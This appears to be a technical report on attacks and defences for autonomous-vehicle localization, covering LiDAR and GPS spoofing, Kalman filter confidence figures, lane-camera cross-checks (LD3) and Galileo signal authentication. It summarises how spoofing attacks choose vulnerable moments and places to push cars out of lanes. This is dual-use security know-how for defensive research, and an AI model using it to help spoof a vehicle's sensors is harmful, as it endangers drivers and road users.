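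The formula can greatly understate the error. If 1,000 points on the walls beside a car each have an independent error of 3 cm, the calculated standard deviation of the sideways position is 3 cm divided by the square root of 1,000, or about 1 mm. According to Autoware's documentation, the real error of LiDAR matching is about 10 cm even in favourable places. The points share many errors, such as those from the map or the sensor's mounting, and averaging does not remove them.

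In a repetitive scene, such as a row of identical columns 5 m apart, a scan fits almost equally well when the position estimate is off by one column. The Hessian describes only the fit near the estimated position, so it gives the same tiny variance whether the estimate is right or off by a column. Apollo's method measures how widely the good matches spread, so it could reveal a second candidate, but only one within the search area.

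In an altered scene, part of the scan supports the wrong position. If 400 of the 1,000 points come from a surface 1 m to one side of where the map shows it, a simple least-squares match moves the estimate by 40 cm. $\mathbf{H}$ stays the same because the number of points and the direction of the surfaces have not changed. The fit gets worse, with a typical distance of 49 cm per point. But even if the software uses that figure for $\sigma$, it reports a standard deviation of only 1.5 cm for an error of 40 cm.

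Autoware avoids these miscalculations by using preset variances for LiDAR matching, but its LiDAR $R$ therefore cannot rise during an attack. The only internal warning left is the match score, which measures how well the scan fits the map. If the score falls below a threshold, Autoware rejects the position.

### Attacks on LiDAR locators

LiDAR spoofing uses a laser to add false points to a scan or suppress real ones. In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) tested it on a moving ground vehicle from a roadside device. They assumed that the attacker knows the vehicle's route and LiDAR type, and that the vehicle locates itself by LiDAR alone. They ran three common localization programs and measured how far each estimated path strayed from the true one.

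| Localization program | Error with points removed | Error with false points added |
|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 8.4 m | 4.8 m |
| A-LOAM | 6.1 m | 4.1 m |
| hdl_localization | 4.2 m | 2.8 m |

Of the three programs, hdl_localization is the most similar to a driverless car's locator because it matches scans to a stored map. It also had the smallest errors, but even 2.8 m is enough to put a car in the next lane. The researchers limited the LiDAR's range to 50 m to make some parts of the course more vulnerable than others, which probably made the attack easier.

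Nagata and colleagues used the Hessian to choose where to attack. They looked for the direction in which a scene fixes the position most weakly, then for places where the points that matter most in that direction are close enough together for one device to reach them. In simulations, two of the three programs had average errors below half a metre except at the most vulnerable places, where averages ranged from about 1.8 to 4.1 m. The third, KISS-ICP, was less predictable, and false points caused an average error of 7.7 m even at places in the second most vulnerable group.

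A covariance calculated from the same Hessian might therefore help to predict, before an attack, where a locator is vulnerable. Nagata and colleagues did not record a match score or a covariance under attack, so it is unknown whether the covariance would also reveal an attack in progress. The formula suggests that this depends on the type of attack. Removing points makes $\mathbf{H}$ smaller, so the calculated variance should rise. Adding a false wall makes $\mathbf{H}$ larger, so the variance could fall while the error grows.

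Later work makes that second possibility more worrying. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) designed false structures that shift the match consistently in one direction, even in places with plenty of real features. In simulations with three localization programs, two of which also use inertial sensors, 87% of these attacks caused an error of at least 3 m, compared with 23% for a plain false wall. Nagata and colleagues detected the attacks by comparing the LiDAR estimate with inertial measurements. They did not report the matching software's estimate of its own accuracy.

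### When the match score reveals the error

Tanaka, Nomoto and colleagues (2025), in *WIP*, tested an internal check in the Normal Distributions Transform (NDT), a matching method that divides the map into cells and describes the surfaces in each cell by a bell-shaped distribution. The score is high when the scan points fall where the distributions are dense. NDT ignores scan points that have no mapped surface nearby, so randomly placed false points have little effect. The researchers instead simulated false copies of real walls and poles. The copies start in the right place and gradually move.

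The tests ran Autoware in a driving simulator, with the car waiting at a traffic light and the score threshold at its default. The table gives the largest error, averaged over five runs.

| Scene | LiDAR alone | LiDAR with inertial and speed data |
|---|---|---|
| Tall buildings | 9.0 m | 7.0 m |
| Low-rise city street | 23.9 m | 7.1 m |
| Rural road with a cottage | 13.4 m | 12.3 m |
| Rural road with two poles | 8.7 m | 8.7 m |

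In the runs with LiDAR alone, the error stopped growing when the score fell below the threshold, so the check worked, but only after the estimate was at least 8.7 m off. The false points made up no more than about an eighth of the scan. Much of the rest probably came from surfaces such as the road, which fit the map almost equally well further along the street.

The results with inertial and speed data are more troubling, because the filter moved its position by at least 7 m even though those sensors accurately showed that the car was standing still. Tanaka and colleagues did not report the filter's $P$ or any covariance from the matching. With Autoware's usual preset variances, $R$ would have been the same at the end of the attack as at the start, and $P$ would have stayed low as long as the filter kept accepting the LiDAR positions.

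The errors were mainly forward or backward. On a straight road, such errors are less dangerous than sideways ones, but at a junction they are not. In simulated drives, a 4.9 m error made the car turn too early and enter the opposing lane, and a 6.4 m error put it on the pavement. In both cases the car also missed a stop line.

The score falls as the estimate moves away from the true position, so it may contain more information than a single threshold uses. Tanaka and colleagues suggest giving the LiDAR position less weight when the score or the number of matching steps looks poor, in effect raising $R$ before the threshold is reached. They have not tested this, and it could make GPS spoofing more effective. NDT starts each search from the previous match or from the filter's estimate. If it starts from an estimate that spoofed GPS has already moved, the score may drop even though the laser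 scan is genuine. Raising the LiDAR $R$ in response would then give even more weight to the false GPS positions.

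## What independent checks add to a filter's confidence figure

Neither $P$ nor a sensor's own $R$ reliably rises under attack, so a vehicle has to compare its position with another source. The comparison helps only if the attacker does not control that source. A second GPS receiver on the same car would probably agree with the first during spoofing, because both receive the same false signals. A LiDAR locator is only partly independent if it starts its search from a position that spoofed GPS has already shifted.

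The vehicle also has to compare two sources before it fuses them, because fusion turns a disagreement into one confident position.

### Two confident positions that cannot both be right

Suppose GPS puts a car 1.2 m left of the lane centre and the LiDAR locator puts it exactly at the centre. Each reports a standard deviation of 10 cm. If both figures are right and the errors are independent, the gap should have a standard deviation of about 14 cm, so 1.2 m is more than eight times too large. In the form of the chi-squared test,

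$$\frac{(z_1-z_2)^2}{R_1+R_2}=\frac{1.2^2}{0.01+0.01}=72$$

The usual threshold is 3.841, so a value of 72 shows a clear conflict. Swapping the two positions also gives 72, so the test doesn't show which one is false. The reported variances don't show this either. If GPS reported 5 cm and LiDAR 20 cm, the gap would still be far too large, and the smaller GPS figure could come from a consistent set of false signals.

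A weighted average of the two original positions would put the car 0.6 m left of centre with a standard deviation of 7 cm. This standard deviation is lower than either source's, even though the average is 0.6 m wrong whichever source is genuine.

When a filter rejects a LiDAR position as an outlier, it discards evidence that GPS and LiDAR disagree. A separate comparison of the two would preserve that evidence. To decide which to trust, the car needs a third source that the attacker has not reached, or a way to test whether a signal is genuine.

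### Comparing the fused position with lane lines

Shen's group proposed using the car's front camera as the extra source. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* describes their defence, LD3, which uses lane detection, the technology that keeps many ordinary cars centred in their lanes. Apollo's fusion does not use lane detection, and the group found that LiDAR locators depend very little on lane markings.

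LD3 calculates the car's distance from the lane centre twice, once by looking up the fused position on a map ($D_{\text{fused}}$) and once from the lane lines in the camera image ($D_{\text{lane}}$). It then adds up the disagreement over time:

$$S_i=\max\left(0,\;S_{i-1}+|D_{\text{fused}}-D_{\text{lane}}|-b\right)$$

The allowance $b$ covers ordinary differences between the two. LD3 raises an alarm when $S$ exceeds a threshold. The formula does not contain $P$, so an unjustifiably low $P$ can neither trigger nor suppress the alarm.

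The group tested LD3 against FusionRipper in four ways.

| Test | Attacks detected | False alarms | Result after detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four recorded KAIST drives | 562 of 562 | None | Every car stopped in its lane |
| Night drive of about 25 km | 98 of 98 | None in 98 segments | Average final error of 0.17 m |
| Apollo's software in a simulator | 40 of 40 | None in 40 runs | Every car stopped in its lane |
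| Real vehicle running Autoware | 6 of 6 | None | Final error within 0.1 m |

These results are strong for a first test, but the recordings make detection look faster than it would be. The group assumed that an error $e$ in the fused position moves the car by $e$ the other way. They shifted the camera measurement accordingly but apparently left the full error in the fused position too, which makes the gap between the two $2e$. On the road, that gap is $e$ when the camera measurement is correct, however the car steers. In the group's published example, LD3 detected the attack at 0.36 m, about half the 0.7 m that its settings should require. The simulator and vehicle tests avoid this problem because the car steered in response to the attack.

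The false-alarm figures also come from little driving. The 98 night segments, each about 250 m long, produced no false alarms, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3% per segment. The vehicle test checked the alarm and the steering but not the camera, because Autoware's lane detector could not supply lane positions in a usable form. The test took them from the map and the unspoofed localization output instead.

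Independence alone would not have produced these results. The group also tried SAVIOR, a detector for small robots. It predicts motion from control commands, which GPS spoofing does not affect, but it did only slightly better than random guessing. On one drive, a vehicle model of the kind it uses was wrong by an average of 1.08 m after one second, more than enough to hide a dangerous error.

### Stopping safely after an alarm

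A driverless car that detects an attack still has to steer while it stops. At 27.3 m/s, the average highway speed at detection, stopping at LD3's braking rate of 4 m/s² takes about seven seconds and 93 m. In simulations where the car only braked and kept steering by the fused position, more than 75% of the attacks on one highway drive still reached their goal, even though LD3 had detected every one.

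LD3 therefore fuses the camera measurement with the suspect position while the car stops. The group did not want to weight them by reported uncertainty alone, since an attacker may influence it. They gave each source a variance that also depends on how far it has recently placed the car from the lane centre:

$$R_{\text{fused}}=\lambda\sqrt{\frac{\sum|D_{\text{fused}}|}{\sum|D_{\text{lane}}|}}+(1-\lambda)P_{\text{fused}}$$

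The camera's variance uses the inverse ratio and the camera's own uncertainty, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. If the fused deviations total four times the camera's and $\lambda$ is 1, a simple weighted average gives the camera 80% of the weight. With this correction, none of the 562 attacks succeeded. Four pushed the car over a lane line while it was braking, but the car returned to its lane before stopping.

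The correction is itself a fusion method, so it can also favour the wrong source. It assumes that the false source shows the larger deviation, but control software constantly steers the fused position toward the lane centre. If the false position moves slowly, the fused deviation could stay small while the camera correctly measures a growing deviation, and the formula would then penalize the camera. The simulator and vehicle tests used only one attack recording, the group's most aggressive, so they do not show how well the correction handles a slow attack.

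Stopping in a live lane is itself dangerous. The group argues that a following driver who keeps a safe distance and speed should be able to stop too, and that leaving the lane would be worse. The comparison is reasonable, but their tests did not measure rear-end collisions. Even if the detector never made a mistake, an attacker could stop cars on a highway by spoofing them without hiding the attack.

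### Attackers who adapt to the camera

An attacker who knows about LD3 can try to keep the error below its alarm threshold. The group calculated that such an attacker could cause an error of up to 0.7 m if the camera measured perfectly. If the attacker could also exploit the camera's rare large errors, the limit would rise to 1.14 m on the local drives and 1.29 m on the highway drives.

The group considers these limits safe because a car had to deviate by 1.3 m to leave the road on its local roads and by 1.9 m on its highways. On the narrower local road described at the start, a deviation of 0.7 m would put Apollo's reference car well over the line, and 1.14 m would take it off the road. A stricter threshold would cause false alarms, since the camera and the fused position differed by up to almost 0.6 m without any attack.

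Attackers can also deceive the camera. *Discovering New Shadow Patterns for Black-Box Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) reports that shadows on the road surface made lane detection steer a vehicle off the road every time at speeds above 10 mph. LD3 resisted a different camera attack, a dirty-looking patch on the road. In tests of the stopping phase, the average largest error was 0.08 m. However, a patch that triggers the alarm still makes the car stop.

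LD3 is not designed for simultaneous attacks on the camera and the fused position. The group thinks these would be hard to coordinate, because a FusionRipper attacker cannot predict where a take-over will occur. LD3 also switches off where the map shows no lane markings, as at many junctions. The group answers that only 15 of 1,813 attack starting points led to success in such places, and this argument is also stronger if the attacker cannot predict where a take-over will occur. The later work on motion and surroundings weakens both arguments, because an attacker may be able to predict some vulnerable moments. Cars often accelerate at junctions, so LD3 could miss a larger share of attacks if the attacker chooses the place.

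Lane detection also measures only the position within a lane. If the fused position moved by exactly one lane width while LD3 was off, the two measurements would agree again when the markings returned. If the error were along the road, they would agree throughout.

Other uses of the camera cover some of these gaps. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* tests a model that interprets images together with speed, acceleration and turning data. The method compares the manoeuvre identified by the model with the one implied by the satellite positions. On drives in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, it correctly classified every simulated wrong-turn and false-motion attack, and 88–93% of those that froze the reported position while the car moved. But it does not target slow drift within a lane or attacks that also compromise the camera.

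### Two methods that use uncertainty differently

A designer can also change the filter itself. *An Anti-spoofing Model based on MVM and MCCM* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposes two changes to a Kalman filter that combines GNSS, inertial and LiDAR data. The first monitors the measurement variance and limits the effect of GNSS positions with large errors. The second sets a minimum for the covariance matrix, so that the filter gives more weight to the LiDAR positions between two GNSS readings.

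The second change appears to stop $P$ from falling below a floor. In the earlier take-over example, the filter's standard deviation fell from 60 cm to 19 cm after one false GPS reading, which made the filter reject LiDAR. If the standard deviation had stayed at 60 cm until the next LiDAR position, the filter would have accepted that position and removed about 97% of the error. The floor should apply only to LiDAR updates, because a higher $P$ would also give the next false GPS reading more weight.

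Chang and colleagues report that their model significantly reduced spoofing errors on real-world data without affecting normal accuracy. But the model relies on genuine LiDAR data, so it offers little protection if an attacker also deceives the LiDAR locator.

Liu and Papadimitratos (2025), in *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information*, bring in outside positions from Wi-Fi and mobile networks. Their method smooths each source's recent positions, using speed and inertial data to exclude impossible movements. It then estimates each source's variance $\hat{\sigma}_m^2$ from how much its positions scatter around the smoothed path, and combines the sources. Leaving out the averaging over time, the combined position is

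$$\mu=\frac{\sum_m \hat{p}_m/\hat{\sigma}_m^2}{\sum_m 1/\hat{\sigma}_m^2}$$

where $\hat{p}_m$ is the smoothed position from source $m$. An anomaly detector examines both the gap between $\mu$ and the current GNSS position and the combined uncertainty. Uncertainty therefore helps to determine how suspicious a gap is, much as it does in an innovation test. Liu and Papadimitratos found that including it improved detection.

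In tests on simulated FusionRipper attacks with simulated network positions, the method detected 88% of false positions at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 99% at a rate of 10%. Under real spoofing in a Norwegian village, where network positions were sparse, the version without inertial data detected 36–54% at false-alarm rates of 5–15%. Adding inertial data improved detection by up to 32%.

The tests counted a GNSS position as false only if it was more than 10 m off, so these figures measure protection against being sent to the wrong place, not against leaving a lane. A 5% false-alarm rate would also be far too high for a car that stopped at every alarm.

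The method assumes that the network and inertial data are genuine. It excludes GNSS positions that raise an alarm from later calculations but keeps the rest. A slow drift in the GNSS positions could therefore enter the combined position used to check them. False positions that follow a smooth path would also get a large weight because they scatter little.

### What signal authentication settles

Cryptographic authentication tests whether a signal came from the satellites, so it can help where a comparison of positions cannot. A receiver needs each satellite's navigation message, which gives the satellite's orbit and clock data, and the signal's travel time, which gives the satellite's distance.

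Galileo, the European satellite system, now authenticates its navigation messages through a service called OSNMA, which became operational on 24 July 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). Since December 2025, newly registered trucks and buses in the EU have needed a tachograph that supports OSNMA. But most autonomous vehicles in use have older receivers that cannot process authenticated signals, according to *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation*.

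A receiver can verify that a message is authentic and still calculate a false distance from it. *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (2026) explains that an attacker can replay a genuine message with false timing and still pass OSNMA's check. *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025) describes further attacks that exploit the receiver's dependence on a correct clock. OSNMA also does not yet authenticate GPS messages, though Simon (2026) lists this as a planned addition in *OSNMA definition, status and future developments*.

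Galileo's forthcoming Signal Authentication Service (SAS) is meant to protect the distance measurement. The satellites encrypt the code that receivers use to time the signal. A receiver downloads encrypted excerpts of this code in advance and records a short piece of the live signal. When OSNMA later releases the key, the receiver decrypts the excerpt and checks whether it matches the recording.

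On 16 September 2026, receivers in Norway and the Netherlands used five Galileo satellites to calculate the first real-world positions with the Signal Authentication Service (SAS), including under deliberate spoofing (European Space Agency, *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions*, 2026). The service is not yet operational, and the agency expects validation and accreditation in 2027.

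SAS will make false signals much harder to generate, but an attacker who records genuine signals and quickly rebroadcasts them also rebroadcasts the encrypted code. The test receiver in *Beyond OSNMA* (Fernandez-Hernandez, 2026) therefore checks separately for replayed signals. In the paper's example configuration, the receiver authenticates signals every 30 seconds. On average, both FusionRipper and the motion-timed attack pushed a car off the road in less time than that, so a car would still need other protection between authentications.

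Authentication also cannot keep a signal available. RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026), from a foundation that promotes resilient navigation, reports a Finnish finding that strong jamming can degrade OSNMA. If the receiver then rejects unauthenticated signals, it avoids a false position but leaves the car without GPS.

### How a designer can use $P$

Shen and colleagues' synthetic tests support treating a high $P$ as a good reason for caution, but what the car should then do rests more on inference. Driving more slowly shortens the stopping distance. A car braking at 4 m/s² needs 28 m to stop from 15 m/s but only 7 m from half that speed. The drawback is that fog, a poor map or an attacker who can raise $P$ would also slow the car.

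A car could also limit its reliance on GPS while $P$ is high. In the one-dimensional filter with a standard deviation of 60 cm, capping the GPS gain at 0.2 would cut the largest shift one false reading could cause from 1.12 m to 25 cm. The filter would then correctly report a standard deviation of 48 cm and accept LiDAR positions up to 96 cm from its estimate. But a genuine GPS reading would also remove only 20% of an existing error instead of 90%, which matters most when LiDAR is poor. These figures are only calculated, so a designer would need to test the cap on a full filter.

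A low $P$ should never clear an alarm. The filter equations and Yang Liu and colleagues' simulations firmly support this rule. It would be safer to clear the alarm only after independent sources have agreed for some time and the receiver has passed a reset or an authentication check. These conditions are inferences from how the attacks work, and they would keep some cars out of service after false alarms.

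A vehicle's developers could test how much protection a low $P$ gives it by injecting the same bias into the GPS input at several matched levels of $P$. They would need to keep the motion, the sensor variances and the LiDAR positions the same in each run, then record the largest error, the time to reach it and whether an alarm sounded. Repeating the runs with a biased LiDAR position would show whether the vehicle had exchanged a vulnerability to GPS bias for a vulnerability to LiDAR bias.

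The results should include the worst moments as well as the average, because most of the attack's success on the Apollo drive in the FusionRipper experiments came from waiting for a weak moment. Developers could report the highest $P$, how long it stayed high and the largest error from any starting point. They should also report how many starting points they tested, since the largest error found will tend to grow with that number.
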